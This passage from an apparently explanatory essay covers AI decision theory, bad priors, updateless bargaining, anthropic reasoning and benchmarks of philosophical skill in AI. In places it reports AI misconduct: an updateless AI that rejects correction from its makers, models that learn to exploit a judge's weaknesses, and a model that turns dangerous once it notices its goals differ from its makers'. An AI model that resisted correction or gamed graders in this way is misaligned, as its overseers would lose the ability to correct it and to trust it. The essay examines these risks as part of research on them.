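Three more mornings make the odds 1,000 to 1. If each observation favoured the hypothesis only twofold, the AI would need about 40 mornings to reach even odds. The starting odds were absurd, but the AI recovers within a winter. If it had given the hypothesis zero probability, it would never recover, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

The AI would not repair its prior just by thinking about it. To decide whether a different prior would serve it better, it has to estimate how things would go with each, and it makes that estimate with the prior it already has. Its decision therefore depends on the prior it is trying to evaluate.

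An AI will never get evidence about some hypotheses. Suppose it assigns odds of 1 to 10¹² to the hypothesis that most distant civilizations reason as it does. If no signal from them can ever arrive, those odds may never change, and they could determine whether the AI accepts an acausal trade. DiGiovanni notes that an agent also has to rely heavily on its prior if it ignores obtainable evidence to protect its bargaining position.

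An AI can also give a hypothesis zero probability without anybody intending it. An agent using Solomonoff induction, a well-known ideal of learning, considers every computer program that could generate its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose aliens arrive with a box that they say can tell whether any given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so none of the programs the agent considers corresponds to a genuine box. The agent could therefore never be persuaded that the box is genuine, although a person who might at first think the aliens were probably lying could be.

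Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, asked how an AI should deal with uncertainty if no universal prior of this kind would be adequate. Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that the universe is computable, and is only meant to do at least as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities. If people's reasoning about the box is computable, the method already includes that reasoning among its programs. This defends the method's predictions well, since the agent would soon learn to expect correct answers from the box. The reply is less helpful when the agent has to choose between hypotheses that make the same predictions, as it may have to with places it can never observe.

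### An agent that is afraid to look

An agent can fail to recover from a bad prior even if it gives the truth a nonzero probability and the evidence it needs is within reach. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI gives some probability to every computable environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, though no real computer could run it.

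Take any policy that a computer could follow, such as always choosing as CDT recommends. Now give the agent a prior with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a hell hypothesis, on which the world behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy and then gives it no reward ever again. As long as the agent obeys, the hell hypothesis and the ordinary one predict exactly the same observations, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. If rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, departing from the policy can be worth at most

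(100/101) × 0 + (1/101) × 1 ≈ 0.0099

The agent therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call a prior that has this effect a *dogmatic prior*. In one of their examples, the agent has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and its policy gets only every third one right. It never tries guessing at random, which would do better. The agent learns to predict the results of its own actions but may never learn what other actions would have led to.

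The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. At odds of 100 to 1 against the ordinary hypothesis, the agent would pick it about once in 101 draws. Within 100 draws, it would have about a 63% chance of trying something new and discovering that there was no hell.

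But exploring looks like a terrible idea under the agent's own prior, so its designers have to build the habit in. Exploring can also be dangerous when the agent's fears are justified. Leike and Hutter describe one exploring agent that must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also note that a sufficiently far-sighted agent learns to act well without extra exploration in a large class of environments where no mistake is permanent. A developer could safely let an AI try unusual ways of stacking a warehouse, but not an irrevocable acausal trade, because the AI could never undo the trade or observe the result.

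Leike and Hutter consider dogmatic priors unnatural, but they report that an attempt to define a natural prior failed. A trained system could end up with something like a dogmatic prior if its training had penalized every departure from some habit. It might then avoid the situations where it would learn that the penalty no longer applies.

### "My copy" and "my planet"

Human values seem to be partly selfish, which is harder to build into an AI than one might think. The discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post by Dai, includes an agent that is about to be copied. One of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, the agent doesn't know which copy it will be:

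Take the pleasure: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Give it to the other copy: 0.5 × 2 = 1

Before it is copied, a selfish agent would like its future self to give rather than take the 1 unit. After the copying, however, the copy with the choice cares only about itself and takes the unit. A selfish agent that foresaw this would change its values before being copied.

Reflection does reveal a problem here, but the agent's solution depends on the values it has at the time. An AI judging by its present values would freeze them by replacing "me" with a fixed description of whoever it cares about at that moment. Dai points out that a person might instead think it was a mistake to let experience narrow her concern, and restore her earlier values. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all. Neither the AI nor the person could observe anything that would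 show which solution was right.

What words like "my" refer to depends on where they are used, just as a note reading "page 40" refers to a different page if somebody moves it to another book. One commenter on the post makes the same point about a position in a computer's memory. If a developer tells an AI to protect "the servers you run on" and then copies it to a second data centre, the two copies may try to protect different servers.

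"My planet" causes a stranger problem for an updateless AI. Suppose it chooses its policy from a standpoint before it knew which planet it was on, and its prior gives a 99% chance to some other planet and 1% to Earth. An acausal bargain would bring 1 unit of benefit to the other planet if the AI is there, at a cost of 10 units to Earth if it is here:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89

The AI accepts the bargain, although its makers on Earth only lose by it. They could have written "Earth" instead, but then they would have had to describe Earth well enough to rule out every similar planet. They would also have had to do this before the AI accepted, because afterwards it would consider a correction from Earth a bad deal.

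### Counting observers

Anthropic reasoning has a similar difficulty. Suppose a company tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the company starts one copy of an AI in a closed room. If it lands tails, the company starts a thousand copies in identical rooms. Each copy knows the setup. What probability should it assign to tails?

One rule gives tails a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair and the AI would have found itself in such a room either way. Another rule counts the observers the AI might be, and gives 1,000/1,001. The company could try to settle this by repeating the experiment a thousand times and recording how often copies that guessed "tails" were right. About 500,000 copies would wake after tails and 500 after heads, so guessing "tails" would be right 99.9% of the time if the company counted copies, but only 50% if it counted tosses. However much data the AI collects, it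 will still have to decide which figure to treat as its success rate.

An updateless AI might try to avoid the question by asking only which policy has the best results. Suppose each copy can pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. If the AI cares about the copies' total winnings, buying is worth about $200:

0.5 × 1,000 × $0.40 − 0.5 × $0.60 = $199.70

If the AI cares about the average per copy, buying loses 10 cents. It no longer needs to decide how likely tails is, but it has to decide how to value its copies, and facts about the coin don't determine that either.

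An agent can't ignore that it is one observer among many. DiGiovanni cites Bostrom's argument that doing so seems incompatible with ordinary science if the universe is large enough. In such a universe, for each possible reading of a faulty instrument, some observer will get that reading, so a reading is evidence only if one assumes something about which observer one is likely to be. DiGiovanni also says that this assumption strongly affects whose values an agent should help when it cooperates with distant civilizations.

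### If the algorithm had chosen otherwise

Under LDT, an agent asks what would happen if its algorithm gave a different output. Since the algorithm is a fixed piece of mathematics, this is much like asking what would happen if 7 were even. We can easily find out what an agent would have done if a coin had landed the other way by running its code with a different report of the coin. If the report is about a digit of π, however, the agent might calculate the digit and find that the report is false. To prevent this, we would have to alter part of the agent's calculation, and as Soto points out, there is no principled way to choose which part.

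An agent with the wrong account of such cases may never get evidence against it. Suppose an agent playing the token game against an exact copy believes that the copy will keep its token whatever the agent does. The agent keeps its own token, and so does the copy. The agent expected this outcome, but it would also have happened if the copy always did the same as the agent.

Exploration could even mislead the agent. Suppose the agent and its copy each give their token away at random 1% of the time, using separate sources of random numbers. When the agent gives, it finds that its copy has kept its token 99% of the time, and concludes that their choices are unconnected. But the separate random numbers broke the connection it was trying to measure. If both used the same random numbers, they would give at the same moments, and the agent would conclude that their choices always match. To know which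 experiment to trust, the agent would already have to understand the connection.

### Fixing Bayesianism by accident

An AI could try to settle questions in decision theory by argument, but it would need some standard for which intuitions to trust. Suppose it finds it plausible that one should follow whatever plan looked best beforehand, but absurd to pay after a coin has landed tails, even if that plan requires it. Reflection can reveal this conflict without determining which intuition to reject. An AI that trusts general principles would pay, while one that trusts its reactions to particular cases would refuse. If either asked whether it was trusting the right sort of intuition, it would probably use the same standard to answer.

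An AI might hope to leave these questions open by committing itself only to what a wiser version of itself would want. DiGiovanni shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever a "maximally wise" version of its present self would have wanted. It defines that version as having its present range of hypotheses, principles for setting priors, and view of what kinds of things exist. Later, it stops fully accepting *Bayesianism*, roughly the view that a rational agent has a probability for every hypothesis and revises it by a fixed rule, and it no longer thinks in terms of priors. But its commitment still refers to a version of itself that does, so it has unintentionally locked itself into Bayesianism.

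Suppose the AI is considering a trade in which it gives up 1 unit and receives 4 if distant agents do their part. If *p* is the probability that they will, the trade is worth 4*p* − 1. The wise adviser, as the AI defined it, has a prior of 0.3, so the trade is worth 0.2 and the AI must accept. But the AI now thinks that no single prior is justified and that any from 0.1 to 0.6 would be reasonable, so the trade could be worth anything from −0.6 to 1.4, and the AI might prefer to wait. Even if it discovered a new hypothesis or a better argument about priors, it would still have to accept if the definition did not allow for either.

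Open-minded updatelessness would avoid this only if its specification covered such changes. DiGiovanni asks what minimum specification would be good enough to lock in, given the downsides of refining it further, and how anyone could tell that it was good enough.

### Help from outside and from within

When an AI's own reflection cannot repair its prior or its definition of wisdom, it can let people decide whether to change them. It then no longer has to rely on the faulty part to approve the repair, which is part of the appeal of decision-theoretically corrigible AI. This works best when the AI asks actual people, since its model of their judgement could share its faults. The people also need a better standard than the AI's. They could easily tell it that "my planet" means Earth, but there is no agreed rule for anthropic reasoning that they could give it.

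Another reply is that humans started with badly flawed standards and have deeply revised some of them. People once assumed that time passes at the same rate for everyone, and later gave that up. They can also take the aliens' box seriously, although their brains are presumably computable. This is some evidence that a mind can get beyond its starting assumptions. But physicists changed their view of time in response to experiments, so that change is little evidence about questions without feedback. The human record also contains only the faults people noticed, so it would omit a flawed standard that everyone still shares.

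Real AI systems may not resemble the ideal agents in these arguments, and this is the most encouraging reply to them. Soto describes actual agents as collections of rules of thumb that selection has preserved, and thinks they are unlikely to choose one policy from one prior and keep it forever. He expects something like a small, slow-learning part that recommends policies to a larger part and sometimes revises its recommendations. Such a system can use one habit to evaluate another. Kimi K2.6 seems to be such a system, since its verdict on cooperating with a twin changed when the question named LessWrong. A developer could use a conflict like that to find out which habit the model would give up, and why.

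If a system's habits of reasoning conflict, a bad argument could change it as easily as a good one. The conflicts may also be temporary. They cost the system money, so a capable system that could edit itself would have reason to remove them, using whichever habit was strongest at the time. Outside correction would therefore be easiest before the system had made itself consistent.

| Component | Can reflection correct it? | Outside help needed |
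|---|---|---|
| Low odds on a testable hypothesis | Yes, with enough observations | Usually none |
| Probability of zero | No, if the AI only updates on evidence | Someone to widen the range of hypotheses |
| Odds on unreachable places | Perhaps by argument, but observations may never come | People's judgement about reasonable starting odds |
| Dogmatic prior | No, while obeying still seems worthwhile | Built-in exploration, where mistakes are reversible |
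| Values that refer to the agent itself | Partly: it can end conflicts between copies by freezing its present values | A decision about whom "my" covers, before copying or commitment |
| Anthropic assumptions | It can find inconsistencies, but data won't choose a rule | A decision about what to count as success |
| Counterfactuals about its own algorithm | Only if it already knows which experiments to trust | A better theory of what such counterfactuals mean |
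| Standards for trusting intuitions | Partly, when intuitions conflict | Judges who use different standards |
| Definition of its "maximally wise" self | No, once it has bound itself to a closed definition | Power for people to revise the definition |

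## How good at philosophy an AI must be, and how anyone could tell

Argument might still correct an AI's decision theory when observations can't. But an AI that relied on argument would have to be good at philosophy. That takes several skills, and it could have some without the others.

### What the AI would have to do

The arithmetic in causal decision theory's case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is correct, so an AI that checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. To revise its theory soundly, the AI would have to notice that the conclusion depends on assigning the same probability to the million being there whether one takes one box or both, and that evidential decision theorists have reasons not to do so.

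An AI would also have to weigh its reactions to particular cases against general principles. Philosophers adjust each to fit the other until they reach *reflective equilibrium*. Suppose an AI feels sure about taking one box when the predictor is right 99% of the time, but is inclined to take both when the predictor is right only 51% of the time. EDT recommends one box even at 51%, because one box is then worth $510,000 on average and both are worth $491,000. The AI might decide that it was inclined to take both only because 51% sounds like guessing, and dismiss that reaction. Or it might conclude that its confidence at 99% never came from EDT. Always siding with the principle would commit it to any absurdity that followed, while always siding with its reactions would leave it unable to use principles to correct them.

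Sometimes the best answer is a theory that nobody has thought of. In 1990, a philosopher who fairly weighed CDT against EDT could not have chosen a logical decision theory, because the modern versions did not exist yet. In his essay for AI Impacts, Thane Ruthenis distinguishes applying existing concepts from finding new ones, which he thinks is harder and is the core of philosophy. He gives the example of chemists who explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, which had to have positive mass in some materials and negative mass in others to fit their experiments. Someone who defended CDT by adding an exception for each new kind of predictor might be making a similar mistake. Ruthenis takes lasting disagreement between specialists as a sign that none of their proposed concepts is right. If that holds for decision theory, an AI that picked the best existing theory would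 pick a wrong one.

The AI must also know when to suspend judgment. In Newcomb's problem it has to take one box or two, but it can do so without settling which decision theory is right. If it thinks LDT is 70% likely to be right and CDT 30%, it can take one box today and keep thinking. If it irrevocably rewrote itself to follow LDT, it would have, by its own estimate, a 30% chance of making a mistake permanent.

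Finally, an AI that reached a sound conclusion would have to be disposed to act on it.

### Knowing how people reflect and reflecting that way

Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) focuses on this last requirement. By "human-like philosophy" he means the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He thinks AI systems will need it because philosophy is one way people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, the idea of "influence" is clear enough when a student is deciding whether to study, but less clear when a program choosing a move can predict that its copy in another building will make the same one. AI systems will face many such cases, including some that people can't understand well enough to give advice on.

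Carlsmith separates the capability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it because he expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability anyway. A superintelligent system could probably predict what thoughtful people would conclude about Newcomb's problem after twenty years of discussion. It might still choose by some other method, just as a historian can explain how a medieval judge would have ruled without wanting to rule that way. He therefore worries more about disposition, but adds that developers who want philosophical help from earlier, weaker systems may have to train the capability deliberately.

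He says "human-like" instead of "correct" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts. Different alien species would plausibly arrive at similar methods for judging whether a new technology is safe, since some methods lead to better predictions than others. They might not arrive at similar methods in ethics, but people could still want an AI to extend their moral concepts as they would. Teaching an AI philosophy might then be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. People may also reflect differently from each other, so developers would have to decide whose way of reflecting to teach.

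It isn't obvious how much of this applies to decision theory. Carlsmith lists it among the subjects where a wrong approach could be catastrophic, because of its effects on conflict and negotiation. If no decision theory is objectively correct, an AI could reflect without error and still adopt one its makers would reject. If one theory is correct, human habits of reflection might even make it harder to find.

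Carlsmith doesn't think people need to solve these problems now, or even to know which procedure would solve them. They could first build AI systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use those systems to work out how to make later ones reflect in more human ways. He is less comfortable postponing the problem of manipulation, because people will be relying on AI advice throughout. An AI might foresee that its operators will favour taking one box if it starts with the players' average winnings, and both boxes if it starts with the friend who can see inside. It can't find out which presentation is fair just by asking them, because the way it words that question could also sway their answer.

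For training, he recommends collecting examples of excellent human philosophy, especially by people who had to extend a principle to a new situation while acting in it. In decision theory, an example might be a negotiator working out how to respond to a rival who has predicted her offer, rather than a journal article about Newcomb's problem. Developers could also inspect how a model reaches its conclusions, and observe what happens when models reflect and perhaps modify themselves in a safely contained setting. Experts could grade reasoning they could not have produced themselves, with help from AI systems when the reasoning became too difficult for them.

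### Grading without an answer key

Graders can check whether an AI knows what EDT recommends, but not whether EDT is right. Epoch AI therefore leaves DTBench's 130 questions about attitudes out of its scores. Carlsmith points out that even long-range forecasters can practise on shorter forecasts and learn how they did, whereas philosophers never get such feedback. Philosophers can find out that their colleagues have come to agree, but they may all be wrong.

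Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem by grading arguments instead of conclusions. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, they collected texts that defend a position and critiques of each text. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on criteria such as how central the point it attacked was to the text, how much it weakened that point, and whether its claims were true.

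People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about whether an objection is any good. Suppose a text argues that we should take both boxes because people who do so usually go home richer. A critic objects that one-boxers usually go home with a million dollars. A causal theorist could rate this objection highly even though she agrees with taking both boxes, because it shows that the text's argument is bad.

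To test how well raters agree, four to six people independently rated about 50 critiques and then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing them. Their final ratings were close for most critiques, including one whose conclusion some raters accepted and others rejected. But if a text rests on the claim that one ought to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and a critique simply denies it, raters have to take a side to grade the critique. Their intuitions also affected how they rated thought experiments. A model could therefore raise its score by learning the raters' opinions, whether or not those opinions were right. A single researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

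### What current models can do

In September 2025, the best model the researchers tested was OpenAI's GPT-5. On critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, GPT-5's ratings differed from Cooper's by about 0.21 on a weighted average of the scales, while Oesterheld's differed from Cooper's by 0.14. Models did about equally well with and without extended reasoning before answering. The researchers' best guess was that developers train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to rating critiques.

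A mistake by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 shows how a model can miss the premise that matters. A text presented a moral conclusion as following from two plain facts: that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". The model gave this critique 0.9 overall, while three experts gave it between 0 and 0.05. The first premise is a plain fact about what she believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do.

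Models have since improved. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined three tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index, on which random guessing scores 0 and the maximum is 100. One test, LMCA, is an enlarged version of the dataset of rated critiques. Another, ACCoRD, measures whether a model's opinions are consistent with each other. For example, a model shouldn't think it more likely that CDT is correct and popular than that CDT is correct.

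| Test | Weight | Estimated ceiling | What a top score would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA: rate critiques as experts do | 60% | 85 | Whether the experts are right |
| ACCoRD: give consistent probabilities and preferences | 20% | 100 | Whether the consistent opinions are true |
| DTBench: answer factual questions about predictors and copies | 20% | About 100 | Which decision theory to follow |

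The ceiling for LMCA is below 100 because the experts' own ratings are noisy. This puts the ceiling for the whole index at about 91:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on LMCA. Top scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect models to start reaching the benchmark's ceiling in about a year. According to Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts'. A model that rated every critique 0.2 too high would therefore lose no points, even though it would overrate objections to its own decision theory.

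The index provides little evidence about whether a model can invent a theory, and none about whether it would act on one. It also doesn't yet measure how well models write their own critiques. Researchers in neighbouring fields have begun to test how well models apply principles. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that judges with different views of what law is can reach different judgments from the same statutes. Its benchmark has separate tasks for understanding legal philosophy and for using it in legal reasoning. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve leading models could reason from a moral principle to a verdict. A similar test for decision theory could give a model a theory it rejects and a case it has never seen, and check whether it follows the theory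 or reverts to its own opinion.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models are worse at philosophy than PhD students and professional philosophers but better than most undergraduates. This is a personal impression, not a test result.

### Form without substance

Dai worries that AI systems could imitate the form of philosophy without the substance. An essay on Newcomb's problem can define its terms, answer objections and reach a modest conclusion without giving a good reason for it. Non-specialists may not notice. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, reports that the early model GPT-3 could convincingly imitate philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, especially to non-specialist readers, but that professionals noticed subtle differences.

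AI graders can be fooled too. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an experiment in which Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small language model, rated critiques from the LMCA dataset. In one test set, a human expert had given 100 of the critiques 0.1 or less. Before any special training, the model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the AI-written critiques in this group, but to only 10% of the human-written ones. The AI-written critiques may have scored higher because they sounded fluent or confident. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because the dataset's makers had deliberately included some critiques that AI judges overrated.

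After the researchers trained the model on expert ratings, it scored none of these critiques 0.9 or higher. It still outperformed the untrained version when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not just memorized their wording. This is encouraging, since the training used only a few hundred rated critiques. But the researchers expect problems if developers use such a judge to train other models, because those models could learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of learning to reason better.

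More reflection may not help. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models repeatedly found counterexamples to an analysis of a concept and revised the analysis to handle them. With more rounds, the analyses got longer, but not necessarily better. An AI that revised its decision theory this way could end up with a long list of exceptions and no better idea of what makes a choice rational.

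Asking the system about itself probably won't help much either. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay who claimed to be an AI agent running on Claude Opus wrote that it couldn't tell whether its philosophy was "human-like or merely human-like-shaped". Readers can't tell from the comment, because either kind of system could have written it.

### Letting each generation judge the next

People can often recognize better philosophy than they can write, and Bentham's Bulldog bases a proposal on this. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, whatever the systems conclude, so a causal decision theorist would give high marks to a brilliant case for one-boxing. Developers would use the grades to produce systems somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

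This requires every generation to recognize philosophy better than its own, and to reward the real thing instead of a good imitation. A judge like the untrained Qwen would get the process off to a bad start. Even a small risk at each step adds up. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, the chance that ten in a row will do so is only about 60%:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A later generation that had lost those standards might not notice, since it would be using its own standards to grade.

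Equally skilled philosophers might also reach different conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog allows that an ideal Kantian may be no better or worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian, and the same could be true of an ideal causal theorist and an ideal updateless one. Developers could then keep rewarding skill without getting any closer to the right decision theory. He answers that if philosophical skill were purely formal, it would be hard to explain how people know as much philosophy as they do. He is confident, for instance, that average utilitarianism is false, although its defenders could hold it consistently. This reply will persuade only people who think philosophers have such knowledge. In decision theory, the logical theories might be an example of such knowledge, but causal theorists would say they are a mistake.

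He suggests training several lines of AI systems and trusting them where they converge. But their agreement would be weak evidence if they all started with the same human graders and books, as today's language models do.

### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

Bentham's Bulldog thinks researcher Carl Shulman's proposal is arguably more promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different *epistemic constitutions*, or broad approaches to reasoning. One might put more weight on simplicity, while another might trust reactions to particular cases over general principles. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the best performer the questions whose answers can't be checked.

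The plan assumes that reasoning that does well on checkable questions will also do well on uncheckable ones. That seems plausible for some habits. A system that ignores evidence against its favourite hypothesis will make bad forecasts, and will probably be a bad philosopher too. But two systems could get identical scores in physics and still disagree about Newcomb's problem, because their physics answers didn't depend on how they would settle it. Forecasting might even reward the wrong habit. A weather forecaster loses nothing by assuming that the world is independent of its own reasoning, because the weather is. But decision theories disagree about that assumption in Newcomb's problem.

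Developers could add games with copies and predictors to the tests, but the rival theories disagree about how to score the results. Developers would also have to build several superintelligent systems before they knew how good any of them was at philosophy.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that checkable questions may not supply the right starting intuitions, which could matter a lot in ethics. He suggests combining the views of several systems that did well, so that the peculiarities of any one would have less effect. He also thinks developers might not need a special method, because the general intelligence that makes a system superintelligent could make it good at philosophy too. Our ancestors didn't evolve to solve Newcomb's problem, yet people can think about it. But general intelligence might only make a system's views more consistent, and they would still be wrong if the system started from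 the wrong intuitions. He gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and does not predict when they would do it.

### How much competence a handover needs

Greenblatt doubts that anyone needs extreme philosophical competence before a handover. In an online exchange, he said he would take that requirement much more seriously if people had to align vastly superhuman systems themselves, but his plan leaves that work to the first AIs they defer to. He agrees that developers may need careful conceptual thinking, because they won't be able to test everything that matters, and that Anthropic's leaders might fail at it. But he rejects the claim that the preparation is likely to take something like 10 to 30 years of difficult philosophical work.

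Greenblatt's critic in the exchange thought that developers very likely need to think carefully, and that there was a moderate chance the longer programme was necessary. The critic suggested that AI systems could help shorten a pause of 10 to 30 years to between 3 and 10, even if people didn't trust them enough to let them run for long. The critic expected Greenblatt to notice if such a pause was necessary, but would have bet against Anthropic's decision-makers being competent enough. Whoever decides whether an AI is good enough at philosophy must therefore be fairly good at it too.

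Greenblatt has also said that AI systems would probably be good enough if their judgement were comparable to that of any one of four people he names, who disagree enormously. They can't all be right, so he is describing the judgement an AI needs to keep a long process on course, not the ability to reach the correct answer.

Making AI systems better at philosophy may also be risky. People who favour it argue that a developer could then get good judgement from a smaller model, which would be less able to deceive people. Critics reply that a model that reasons better about its goals is also more likely to discover that they differ from its makers'. A model with slightly wrong goals might work reliably for years because it had never thought them through, then become dangerous when it did.
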